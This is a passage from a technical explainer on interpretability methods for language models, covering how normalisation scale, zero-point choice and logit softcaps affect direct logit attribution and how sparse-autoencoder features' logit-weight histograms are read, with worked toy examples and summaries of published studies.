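In an appendix, Liu and Deng check whether normalising each feature separately distorts their results. For 128 attention heads from eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, they scored features by how strongly each takes part in attention, once with the per-feature normalisation and once with none. They compared the two orderings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. The mean correlation was between 0.902 and 0.985 for features acting as queries, which determine what a position attends to, and between 0.876 and 0.980 for features acting as keys, which determine what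 attracts attention. Their findings about attention were qualitatively the same either way.

This is good evidence for the attention findings but only weak evidence about logit weights. The scores involve no unembedding, and the baseline uses no normalisation, whereas the model would use the scale of the actual stream. Liu and Deng acknowledge the second limit and explain that measuring the actual scale would require running the model on text, which their method is designed to avoid. Under RMSNorm, the formula above shows that the scale does not change the order of tokens within one feature. It can change the order of features for one token, and the appendix does not measure by how much.

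### Removing a feature changes the scale

Freezing the scale makes contributions additive, but the model would compute a new scale if the feature were removed. In the example, removing the feature subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0, −1, −1) from the centred stream and leaves (−1, 2, −0.5, −0.5). The standard deviation of this vector is 1.173, down from 2.

| | A | B | C | D | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
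| Feature present | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature removed, scale frozen at 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −3.0 |
| Feature removed, scale recomputed | −4.26 | 0.85 | −1.28 | 1.28 | −5.12 |

With the normalisation scale frozen, the calculation underestimates the change in the logit gap between A and B by about 40%. The probability of A falls from 44% to 1.9% with the scale frozen and to 0.2% with it recomputed.

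The last row is the row above it multiplied by 2 / 1.173, or about 1.71. For any feature, recomputing the scale multiplies all the remaining logits by the old scale divided by the new one, leaving aside the constant from the learned bias. The frozen calculation therefore gets the order of the tokens after the removal right, but it gets the gaps between their logits wrong, and so how confident the model would be.

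The two calculations can disagree completely. For example, a feature might write (1, 1, −1, −1), which is parallel to the centred stream, with an activation of 1.5. With the scale frozen at 2, it contributes 1.5 to A, 1.5 to B and nothing to C or D. Removing it leaves (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which has a standard deviation of 0.5 and normalises to (1, 1, −1, −1) as before, so no logit changes. The smaller divisor makes up for the lost feature. This is a simple case of self-repair, the tendency of a model to compensate when a part is missing.

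The frozen contribution of 1.5 is still useful, because removal effects need not add up to the logits. Suppose the centred stream consisted of four such features, each with an activation of 0.5. Removing any one of them would leave the logits unchanged, so the four removal effects would add up to zero, even though the features together produce all the logits. Frozen contributions would divide the logits equally among the four. The frozen scale is therefore better for dividing up a prediction, while the recomputed scale is better for predicting what an ablation will do.

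### The exact gradient

A third quantity is the gradient, the rate at which a logit changes as the feature's activation f changes slightly. Increasing f by a small amount δ has two effects. It adds δ πu to the centred stream, and it changes σ by δ (πx · πu) / (nσ). Applying the quotient rule to πx / σ, and using the fact that nσ² is the squared length of πx, gives

d logit_t / df = (πu · w_t) / σ − r × logit_t, where r = (πx · πu) / |πx|²

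Here w_t is token t's unembedding column with the gain folded in, and logit_t excludes the constant from the learned bias. The first term is the frozen-scale result. The second term accounts for the change in scale. When the feature increases the length of the residual stream vector, this term shrinks every logit towards zero in proportion to the logit's size.

In the example πx · πu = 4 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8 and |πx|² = 16, so r = 0.5. Subtracting half of the logits (2, 2, 0, 0) from the frozen values (3, 1, 0.5, −0.5) gives a gradient of (2, 0, 0.5, −0.5) per unit of activation. The same result follows geometrically. Removing from πu its part parallel to the centred stream leaves

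(2, 0, −1, −1) − 0.5 × (2, 2, −2, −2) = (1, −1, 0, 0)

and dividing this by 2 and multiplying by the unembedding columns gives the gradient again. A feature gets credit in the gradient for turning the stream in a new direction but not for lengthening it.

The gradient is exact only for very small changes. Multiplying it by the activation of 1.5 predicts that removing the feature would change the A-minus-B gap by −3.0, but the actual change is −5.12. The frozen scale gives the same prediction, because A and B have the same logit and the correction cancels. For the gap between A and C, the actual change is −4.98. The gradient predicts −2.25, which is less accurate than the frozen prediction of −3.75, even though the gradient accounts for the change in scale.

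This toy model exaggerates the problem because a single feature supplies three quarters of the stream's length, measured along the stream's own direction. In a stream with thousands of entries and many active features, most features supply far less, so the gradient should be close to the effect of removal. The frozen result does not approach the effect of removal in the same way, because A's logit changes by 3 per unit of activation with the scale frozen and by 2 in the gradient, however small the activation. If a feature supplies 1% of the stream's length, the correction is about 1% of every logit difference. For a token that leads by 10, the correction is about 0.1, which could be larger than the feature's own frozen contribution.

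Wendler leaves LayerNorm out of the derivation of direct logit attribution and justifies this by noting that a first-order approximation describes LayerNorm well. But that approximation uses the full gradient, including its second term, so the approximation's accuracy does not justify ignoring that term.

Researchers have also used the vanishing gradient for parallel directions to help explain the errors of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts about which of two people receives something. They applied the method to the residual stream before each block, in the original model and in a version without LayerNorm. Contrary to their expectations, removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate. They suspect that the model's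 other non-linear steps cause the errors. The result doesn't show that the final normalisation alone is harmless, because every later layer also lies between the patched vector and the output.

### How large the error is in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues also measured the error that a frozen scale causes in direct logit attribution. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the head's frozen-scale attribution to the correct next token with its exact direct effect, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They calculated the exact effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream, recomputing the normalisation and taking the difference in the logit. The average absolute error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the running example, the frozen contribution to A is 4.5 and the exact effect is 6.26, which is an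 error of 28% by the same measure.

An error of 49% is too large to treat attribution with a frozen normalisation scale as an estimate of what removal would do, even where no later layer intervenes. The error may differ for sparse autoencoder features, because the measurement covers whole attention heads, whose outputs can be a much larger part of the residual stream than one feature's. The measurement also uses the raw logit of one token, while probabilities depend on differences between logits. If two tokens have logits of −100 and −98, rescaling both by 1% moves each by about 1 but changes their difference by only 0.02. The error in logit differences could therefore be quite different from 49%.

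Bricken and colleagues listed a poor approximation of layer normalisation as one way their logit weights could overstate a feature's role, but concluded from later ablations that the problem did not arise in practice. They based that conclusion on features with strong and specific effects, such as the one for Arabic script. A feature that mainly affects the normalisation scale would be much harder to notice from its logit weights.

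### Neurons that work through the scale

Some neurons do mainly affect the scale. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. They call these entropy neurons because the neurons control the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model is unsure. Their large weights were puzzling because training penalises large weights and should shrink any that serve no purpose.

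To find out how these neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured this with the final scale recomputed, which they call the total effect, and with it frozen, which they call the direct effect. The two did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total effect. Baroni and colleagues use "direct effect" for the recomputed version, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

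GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding gives about a dozen directions in it almost no direct effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. They increase the stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. The top token usually stays the same, but its probability falls.

The running example's unembedding has a direction with a similar effect. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1, −3) has a logit weight of 2 for all four tokens. Softmax ignores an equal change to every logit, so judging by these weights, the feature should have no effect on the probabilities. But adding it with an activation of 1 to the centred stream (2, 2, −2, −2) gives (3, 3, −1, −5) and raises the standard deviation from 2 to 3.32. Layer normalisation divides by this larger value, so A's lead over C drops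 from 2 to 1.21 and A's probability falls from 44% to 38%.

Stolfo and colleagues show the practical effect on repeated text. When 100 tokens of web text appear twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident during the second copy. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, because the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents a very high loss when the model is confidently wrong.

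"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" reports entropy neurons, which change a model's confidence through the final normalisation scale, in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't depend on subtracting a mean. The experiments cover neurons in models from 2024 and earlier, and don't show how many autoencoder features work this way. They are still a reason to be careful with any feature that writes a long vector but has nearly equal logit weights for all tokens. Comparing the effect of ablating such a feature with the scale frozen and with the scale recomputed would show whether it acts on confidence in this way.

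### Models without layer normalisation

Another way to deal with the scale is to use a model without one. Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from the four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) by replacing each divisor with a fixed number, its average at the time of replacement. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. They also added a training penalty that discouraged the final scale from varying between positions.

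The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. For GPT-2 XL, the largest, the loss on web text was 2.505 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.480 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On a broader collection of text, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Its median loss was close to the original's, and filtering out sequences with tokens absent from its training text removed the problem.

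With a fixed divisor, the path from the last layer's output to the logits is linear, so a frozen-scale attribution equals the exact direct effect. Fixing the divisor reduced the measured error for attention heads from 49% to zero. Extra training alone did not reduce the error, which was 58% in the model that was trained further but kept its LayerNorm.

Attribution is exact for the model retrained without LayerNorm, but not for the original GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues describe the two as similar internally but advise caution in using one as a stand-in for the other. In GPT-2 Medium, they identified the three strongest confidence neurons, their name for entropy neurons, and replaced each one's activation with its average. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version is also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53, compared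 with 2.86 in the original. Retraining thus makes attribution exact partly by disabling a mechanism that attribution with a frozen scale would have missed, so researchers can't use the modified model to learn how the original sets its confidence.

Small models can be trained without normalisation from the start. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trains transformers on arithmetic without RMSNorm and uses direct logit attribution to divide the correct answer's logit between attention and MLP layers. On modular addition, the MLP layers account for 88% to 99% of the logit. On another addition task, attention accounts for about 60% in a model whose MLP layer consists of several alternative networks. When the researchers trained with RMSNorm, the qualitative patterns remained but the differences between architectures became smaller. Conclusions about which component matters more are therefore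 more likely to carry over to models with normalisation than conclusions about the size of an effect.

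## Choosing a zero point for logit weights

Dividing by the normalisation scale fixes the unit of a feature's logit weights but not their zero point. After centring, and before division by the scale, the feature in the running example has logit weights of 6, 2, 1 and −1 for tokens A to D. At the position worked through above, where the activation is 1.5, B loses probability as the activation rises, even though its weight is positive. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the sign of a single weight may not match the direction in which that token's probability changes.

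### Why only differences between tokens matter

Add the same number c to every logit. Softmax then gives token t the probability

exp(z_t + c) / Σ_s exp(z_s + c) = exp(c) exp(z_t) / (exp(c) Σ_s exp(z_s)) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by exp(c), which cancels, so softmax(z + c) = softmax(z). This property is called shift-invariance. If a feature has the same logit weight for every token, it adds the same amount to every logit. With the scale frozen, it doesn't change any probabilities, however large that weight is.

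The weights (6, 2, 1, −1) and (106, 102, 101, 99) therefore describe the same effect on the model's predictions. Logit weights have no absolute zero, which Bricken and colleagues express by writing that they have "no absolute scale". The differences between weights do have a scale, since a gap of 4 between two tokens has a larger effect than a gap of 0.4.

Training does not supply one either. Suppose someone adds the vector (−2, 0, 0, 0) to every column of the example's unembedding. The centred feature vector is (2, 0, −1, −1), so each logit weight falls by 4 and the weights become (2, −2, −3, −5). B's weight has changed sign. But at every position the edit shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the edited model makes the same predictions as the original on every text, and its training loss is the same too. A penalty on large weights would favour one version over the other, but only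 because one matrix has smaller entries. (If a model uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the edit has to go into a separate copy for the output.)

### The zero points in use

The table gives the example's weights under five conventions, still not divided by the scale. The last row uses the model's probabilities of 0.440, 0.440, 0.060 and 0.060 at the position where the activation is 1.5.

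| Zero point | Value subtracted | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean over the vocabulary | 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Median over the vocabulary | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| A rival token, here B | 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Probability-weighted mean | 3.52 | 2.48 | −1.52 | −2.52 | −4.52 |

The mean and the rival token give the same numbers only because B's weight happens to equal the mean.

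Raw weights are enough for ranking tokens within one feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) lists the tokens with the highest and lowest raw weights to show what a transcoder feature in Qwen-3 models does. Any zero point would give the same two lists. But a high or low rank alone doesn't mean that the feature makes a token more or less likely.

To use the vocabulary mean, a program can subtract the average column of W_U from every column once, then compute all logit weights as usual. This average is taken over tokens, whereas LayerNorm's mean is taken over the entries of the residual stream. In the example, the average column is (1.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25), and its dot product with the centred feature vector is 2, the amount subtracted in the table. Centring W_U a second time changes nothing, because the average of the centred columns is already zero.

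The mean counts every vocabulary entry equally, even though most entries have almost no chance of coming next at any given position. A mean-centred logit weight of 4 for token A therefore means that A's weight is 4 above the vocabulary average, which can be far from the weights of the tokens A competes with.

Bricken and colleagues instead shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero. This suits features like the one for Arabic script. In that feature's histogram of weights, most tokens form a large peak at zero, and the Arabic tokens form a much smaller peak on the far right. The median falls inside the large peak, so a weight of zero indicates a token largely unrelated to the feature. A few very large weights would pull the mean away from that peak but hardly move the median.

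The median works less well when a feature affects about half the vocabulary. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logits of 60% of tokens and nothing to the rest. The median is 1, so after the shift the favoured tokens have weights of 0 and the others have weights of −1, and the feature appears to suppress 40% of the vocabulary. If it favoured 49% of tokens, the median would be 0 and the feature would appear to promote them. With the mean as the zero point, the weights change only slightly, from 0.4 and −0.6 at 60% to 0.51 and −0.49 at 49%. But no choice of zero point can settle whether such a feature promotes one group or suppresses the other, because both describe the same change in the probabilities.

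Comparing a token with a rival token removes the need for an average. The feature's weight for A minus its weight for B is 4 under every convention in the table. With an activation of 1.5 and a scale of 2, the feature contributes 4 × 1.5 / 2 = 3 to the gap between their logits. The choice of rival is easy when a prompt has two plausible continuations, but somewhat arbitrary for open-ended text.

### The gradient of log-probability

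The probability-weighted mean comes from asking how a token's probability changes with the feature's activation f. The logarithm of token t's probability is

log p_t = z_t − log Σ_s exp(z_s)

With the scale σ frozen, each logit z_s changes at the rate w_s / σ, where w_s is the feature's logit weight for token s. Differentiating gives

d log p_t / df = (w_t − Σ_s p_s w_s) / σ

The sum in the bracket is the average of the feature's weights, with each token counted in proportion to its current probability. A token gains probability when its weight is above this average and loses probability when its weight is below it. Adding a constant to every weight raises the average by the same constant, so the choice of zero point does not affect these changes in probability.

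In the example, the average is 0.440 × 6 + 0.440 × 2 + 0.060 × 1 − 0.060 × 1 = 3.52. B's weight of 2 is below the average, so B's log-probability changes at a rate of (2 − 3.52) / 2 = −0.76 per unit of activation. If the normalisation scale is also allowed to change, the rate is −0.88.

Yet removing the feature would leave B less likely than before. With the scale frozen, B's probability is 0.440 with the feature and 0.382 without it. The probabilities at several activations explain how both results hold:

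| Activation | A | B | C | D | Probability-weighted mean of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.382 | 0.109 | 0.490 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.166 | 0.550 | 0.101 | 0.183 | 2.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 5.79 |

When the feature is off, D is the most likely token and the average weight is 0.50. B's weight of 2 is above this average and D's weight of −1 is below it, so a small activation moves probability from D to B. As A becomes more likely, its weight of 6 raises the average. B's probability peaks at about 0.55, when the activation is about 0.9 and the average reaches 2. After that, B loses probability to A faster than it gains it from C and D. At an activation of 1.5, B's probability is past its peak but still higher than when the feature is off.

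The same pattern holds for any feature with a frozen scale. As the activation grows, the average changes at a rate equal to the probability-weighted variance of the weights divided by σ, so it never falls. Each token's probability may therefore rise at first, but once it starts to fall, it keeps falling. Unless the weights are all equal, every token except those with the highest weight eventually loses probability. Dividing the same variance by σ² instead gives the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the feature moves the whole distribution.

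Like the gradient of a logit, this one is a poor guide to the removal of a whole feature. Multiplying B's rate of −0.76 by the activation of 1.5 would put B's log-probability 1.14 higher without the feature, which is a probability of 1.38. For a full removal with the scale frozen, the exact formula is

log p_t(f) − log p_t(0) = f w_t / σ − log Σ_s p_s(0) exp(f w_s / σ)

where p_s(0) is the probability of token s without the feature. The last term is 1.36 in the example and is the same for every token. B's contribution is 1.5, so the feature raises B's log-probability by 0.14, in line with the rise from 0.382 to 0.440. In units of the logit weights, the value subtracted is 1.81. This is the average of the probability-weighted mean as the activation goes from 0 to 1.5, and it is below B's weight of 2.

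### Comparing and adding features

Changing the zero point shifts all of a single feature's logit weights by the same amount. Comparisons between features are more sensitive to the zero point, because the shift can differ from one feature to another. Suppose a second feature has the logit weights (7, 3, 7, 7), made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Weight for token A, measured against | First feature | Second feature |
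|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 7 |
| Vocabulary mean | 4 | 1 |
| Vocabulary median | 4.5 | 0 |
| Token B | 4 | 4 |
| Probability-weighted mean | 2.48 | 1.76 |

The second feature has the larger raw weight for A, but it has the same weight for C and D, so it mainly lowers B relative to the other tokens. A search for the features that most promote A would rank the second feature higher if it used raw weights, and the first feature higher if it used mean-centred weights. The two features tie if A is compared only with B. Each result is correct for a different question, but the ranking by raw weights depends on an offset that doesn't affect the predictions.

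The mean of the combined weights equals the sum of the features' means, but the same is not generally true of medians. If both features have the same activation, their combined weights are (13, 5, 8, 6). The features' means are 2 and 6, and the combined mean is 8. Their medians are 1.5 and 7, which sum to 8.5, but the combined median is 7. Centring each feature by its median and then adding gives (4.5, −3.5, −0.5, −2.5), while adding first and then centring gives (6, −2, 1, −1). The two results differ by 1.5 for every token, so the gaps between tokens are still correct. But the median-centred contributions no longer add up to the median-centred logit, and the mismatch could look like a bug in the sum test. Using a rival token's logit or a probability-weighted mean with fixed probabilities as the zero point avoids this problem, because each is a fixed weighted average of the logits.

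Adding the same constant to every logit weight of a feature doesn't change the order of tokens or the differences between their weights. It also doesn't change the standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), kurtosis (how heavy its extremes are) or Pearson correlation with another feature's weights, because calculating each of these involves subtracting the mean, which removes the constant. It can change the sign of a weight, cosine similarity, the length of the weight vector and any token's share of the total absolute weight.

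| Statistic | Raw | Mean-centred | Median-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, first feature | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Pearson correlation of the two features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of the two features | 0.59 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Length, first feature | 6.48 | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| Length, second feature | 12.49 | 3.46 | 4.00 |
| A's share of absolute weight, first feature | 60% | 50% | 56% |

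The raw cosine similarity of 0.59 comes entirely from the features' positive mean weights, so it is not evidence that their effects are related. After subtracting each feature's mean weight, the cosine similarity equals the Pearson correlation, which is zero here. The second feature's weights also vary less between tokens than the first's, even though its raw length makes it look almost twice as strong.

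Bricken and colleagues used Pearson correlation to compare their Arabic-script feature with its counterpart in a second model, which they trained from a different random starting point. Their median shift had no effect on that comparison because adding a constant to every weight doesn't change a Pearson correlation. A constant shift does affect measures based on raw logit changes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* defines the stability of steering by cosine similarity and its size by vector length, so a steering vector that raised every logit equally could score as strong and consistent without changing any probability.

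### The zero point in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features, input tokens and reconstruction errors combine to produce a prediction on one prompt. Its output nodes are the logits of the most likely tokens. Each edge into an output node measures how much a source node adds to that logit, with attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen. These edges also include paths through attention heads, so they can differ from a feature's direct effect as defined here.

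In the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, as Hanna and Ameisen describe it, the zero point for output nodes is the vocabulary mean. The vector for an output node is the token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector, so a feature that raises all logits equally has no edge to any output node.

The choice of zero point affects how to read the signs in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a small model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. Features related to basketball had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. With the mean as zero, a negative edge means that the feature raises "football" less than it raises the average token, or lowers it more. Other features, for sports in general, promoted both "basketball" and "football". They help explain why the model names a sport,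 but explain little about why it picks one sport over the other.

The mean cannot separate these two roles, and this may explain a result in Hanna and Ameisen's study. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that should follow, "accountant". Even when the model correctly chose "an", the share of the influence on the output that passed through features for the planned word was not large. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the influence passes through features that detect the need for an article and raise both "a" and "an".

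Measuring "an" against "a" would remove whatever a feature adds equally to both. Suppose one feature adds 3 to both articles, while another adds 0.5 to "an" and subtracts 0.5 from "a", and each has a vocabulary mean of zero. In a mean-centred graph, their edges to "an" are 3 and 0.5, but their contributions to the difference between the two logits are 0 and 1. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) supports this option. By default it attributes from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability, but the user can choose any function of the logits, including a difference between tokens.

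The zero point can also determine which features remain in a graph. Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and edges. Their algorithm divides the absolute value of each edge into a node by the total for that node, then uses these shares to compute each source's influence. By default it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits. If the two example features were the only sources for token A and had equal activations, raw weights would give them shares of 46% and 54%. Mean-centred weights would change the shares to 80% and 20%, making the second feature much more likely to be removed.

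Some methods attribute from several logits at once. *ADAG* (2026), which traces and describes circuits of MLP neurons, starts from the sum of the k highest logits. A component that adds c to every logit adds kc to this sum, so the logits need centring first if the scores are to reflect changes in probability. For the two highest logits in the example, A and B, the first feature's total is 8 with raw weights and the second's is 10. After mean-centring, the totals are 4 and −2. Opposite changes to the logits can also cancel in the sum, as when a component raises A by 2 and lowers B by 2.

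### Models that cap their logits

Shift-invariance applies to the numbers that enter softmax. Gemma 2 models first pass each logit through a softcap,

capped logit = s × tanh(z / s)

where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, so the result always lies between −s and s. Adding a constant after the cap still changes nothing. Adding it before the cap does, because the curve is nearly straight around zero and flatter further out.

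With s = 30, the cap hardly changes the example's logits of (2, 2, 0, 0), and A leads C by 1.997 instead of 2. Adding 20 to every logit gives (22, 22, 20, 20), which the cap turns into about (18.75, 18.75, 17.48, 17.48). A's lead over C shrinks to 1.27, and its probability falls from 0.440 to 0.390. A feature with identical logit weights for every token can therefore lower the probability of a capped model's top tokens, even with the normalisation scale frozen.

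For the same reason, running a capped model with a centred W_U changes its predicted probabilities, although the tokens keep the same order because tanh always increases with its input. A researcher can still centre the logit weights to describe a feature, but should leave the model's own unembedding unchanged.

The gradient of log-probability needs one more factor. The slope of the cap at token t is g_t = 1 − tanh²(z_t / s), and the formula becomes

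d log p_t / df = (g_t w_t − Σ_s p_s g_s w_s) / σ

Because g_t differs between tokens, adding a constant to every weight no longer cancels out, so centring the weights loses information. This matters more when the logits are large. At z = 2 the slope is 0.996 and the cap is negligible, but at z = 20 the slope is 0.66. The output nodes that Hanna and Ameisen describe are dot products with unembedding vectors, so in a capped model, edges into those nodes would measure effects on the logits before the cap.

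### How odds change with activation

The odds between two tokens are the ratio of their probabilities. The denominator of softmax cancels in this ratio, so for a model without a cap

p_A / p_B = exp(z_A − z_B)

A feature with activation f multiplies these odds by exp(f (w_A − w_B) / σ), so its effect on the odds grows exponentially with f, even though its contribution to the logits is proportional to f. In the example, (w_A − w_B) / σ is 2, so an activation of 1.5 multiplies the odds of A against B by e³, or about 20, raising them from 0.05 to 1. Doubling the activation to 3 squares this factor, giving e⁶, or about 400.

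Weak activations therefore matter less than their size suggests. Arabic text makes up only 25% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature is barely active, but 98% of those where its activation is above 5. If each unit of activation multiplied the odds of an Arabic token against an English one by 1.5, an activation of 0.5 would multiply them by 1.2 and an activation of 5 by 7.6. Weak activations on non-Arabic text would then do little harm to the predictions, which supports Bricken and colleagues' view that interpreting large activations matters most.

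Probability cannot exceed 1, so it does not grow exponentially even when the odds do. In a model with layer normalisation, the odds also stop growing exponentially at high activations, because a stronger feature increases the divisor. When the activation in the example rises from 1.5 to 3, A becomes 20 times as likely as B under the frozen-scale formula, but only 5.2 times as likely when the scale is recomputed. As the activation grows further, the recomputed ratio approaches a limit of about 26, because the feature's own vector eventually determines both the direction and the length of the residual stream. The exponential rule is therefore more reliable for the activations found in ordinary text than for the very large ones researchers sometimes impose when steering a model.

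### Which zero point to use

The best zero point for explaining why a model chose one word over another is the other word's logit weight. The resulting difference is exact when the normalization scale is frozen, and it doesn't average over irrelevant tokens. Features that raise both words' logits equally cancel out, so the difference cannot explain why those two words were the main candidates.

The vocabulary mean is the better default when there is no obvious rival token, and for any calculation that adds or compares features. The median suits a histogram of one feature's weights, especially when a small group of tokens has high weights and the rest should sit at zero. Raw weights are fine for listing a feature's top tokens. They are also right for checking that a decomposition's terms add up to the model's actual logits, and for calculations that include a softcap.

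Whether a feature makes a token more or less likely at a particular position depends on the model's current probabilities, so the zero point should be the probability-weighted mean of the logit weights. Subtracting this mean gives the effect of a slight change in activation. To find the effect of removing the feature, it is better to subtract its whole contribution from the logits and apply softmax again. This takes no additional run of the model and would have given the correct 0.382 for B.

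## Reading a feature's logit weights as a description of what it does

Even with a zero point chosen, a feature in GPT-2 Small has 50,257 logit weights, too many to read one by one. Researchers usually look at a short list of the tokens with the highest and lowest weights and a histogram of all the weights. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing autoencoder features, shows both beside the passages that activate each feature.

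### What a list of top tokens leaves out

For many features, the upper end of the list is easy to read. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, studied an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's residual stream at layer 8. Feature 6649, a typical one, has a roughly bell-shaped histogram with some outliers on the right, which are words related to statistics. Its lowest tokens form no recognisable group. According to Bloom and Lin, the two ends of a list rarely both make sense.

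A list of ten tokens doesn't show how large the promoted group is. The role of feature 4467 in the same autoencoder was unclear from its Neuronpedia page. When Bloom and Lin split its histogram by whether a token starts with a space, they found that the feature promotes tokens that don't. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 17,000 such tokens, and seeing ten of them probably wouldn't reveal the rule. Even a feature that promotes no particular group of tokens has a top ten, and the list doesn't show how far those tokens stand out from the rest.

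The histogram supplies this missing information. For the Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues, it shows a small peak of Arabic tokens clearly separated from the large peak at zero, so a reader can say with some confidence which tokens the feature promotes.

Bricken and colleagues also examined a feature that fires on base64, a format that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its histogram also has a second group, made up of tokens highly specific to base64, but this group overlaps the main peak, whose right side leans towards tokens that are neutral or slightly typical of base64. They attribute the overlap to the fact that any run of English letters can occur in base64, whereas whether a token belongs to Arabic script is nearly a yes-or-no matter. The token "fr", for instance, could be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. The model may already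 give "fr" a fair probability because of its use in French, which would be a reason for the feature to raise that probability only modestly. Any cut-off between promoted and unpromoted tokens is therefore somewhat arbitrary for this feature.

In both histograms the peak near zero probably consists mostly of interference weights, which do nothing useful for the model.

The histograms of individual neurons are harder to read. The neuron whose activity best matches the Arabic-script feature has some of its highest weights on Russian and Korean tokens. Its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive overall, and some are negative.

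### Predicting promoted tokens from activating texts

Besides studying these hand-picked features, Bricken and colleagues ran an automated test on the wider dictionary. They left out 460 of its 4,096 features because those never or almost never fire. For each feature tested, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation based on examples of tokens on which the feature fires. A language model then used the explanation to predict whether the feature should make a given token likely to come next. Half of the tokens were among those with the feature's highest logit weights and half were other tokens chosen at random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

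The model averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. It would get the same scores by recognising 48% of the tokens for features and 16% for neurons, and guessing the rest. This is good evidence that a feature's activations and outputs tend to agree, because the autoencoder's training used no information about the outputs.

A low score on this test is harder to interpret. A feature could score badly because it promotes a meaningless mixture of tokens, or because it promotes a clear group that its activating texts don't suggest. The test also ignores how strongly a feature promotes its top tokens.

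A smaller manual check gave a similar result. One of the paper's authors scored 162 features and neurons at several levels of activation, without knowing which were which. The rubric covered how well the activations and logit weights fitted the proposed explanation, and a score above 8 meant that the feature or neuron was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

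### Sorting features by the shape of the histogram

Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of histograms, so Bloom and Lin summarise each one with three statistics. The standard deviation s measures how widely the weights spread around their mean m. For a vocabulary of V tokens with logit weights w_t, the other two are

skewness = (1/V) Σ_t ((w_t − m) / s)³

kurtosis = (1/V) Σ_t ((w_t − m) / s)⁴

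Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when the tails are heavier.

To see what these statistics measure, suppose an idealised feature adds the same amount h to the logits of a fraction q of the vocabulary and nothing to the others. Its logit weights then have standard deviation h√(q(1 − q)), skewness (1 − 2q) / √(q(1 − q)) and kurtosis 1 / (q(1 − q)) − 3.

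| Share of vocabulary promoted | Tokens in GPT-2 | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.03h | 31.6 | 998 |
| 1% | 503 | 0.10h | 9.8 | 98 |
| 10% | 5,026 | 0.30h | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 25,129 | 0.50h | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 45,231 | 0.30h | −2.7 | 8.1 |

Skewness and kurtosis depend only on the size of the group, because h cancels. The last row is more naturally described as a feature that suppresses 10% of the vocabulary. It differs from the feature that promotes 10% only in its negative skewness.

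Bloom and Lin use combinations of the statistics to propose types of feature:

- Prediction features have high skewness and a moderate standard deviation, between 0.03 and 0.07. They promote sets such as digits, words in capitals or verbs of a particular form.
- Partition features have a high standard deviation and low kurtosis, and the clearest cases have two peaks. They divide the vocabulary by whether a token begins with a space, a capital letter or both.
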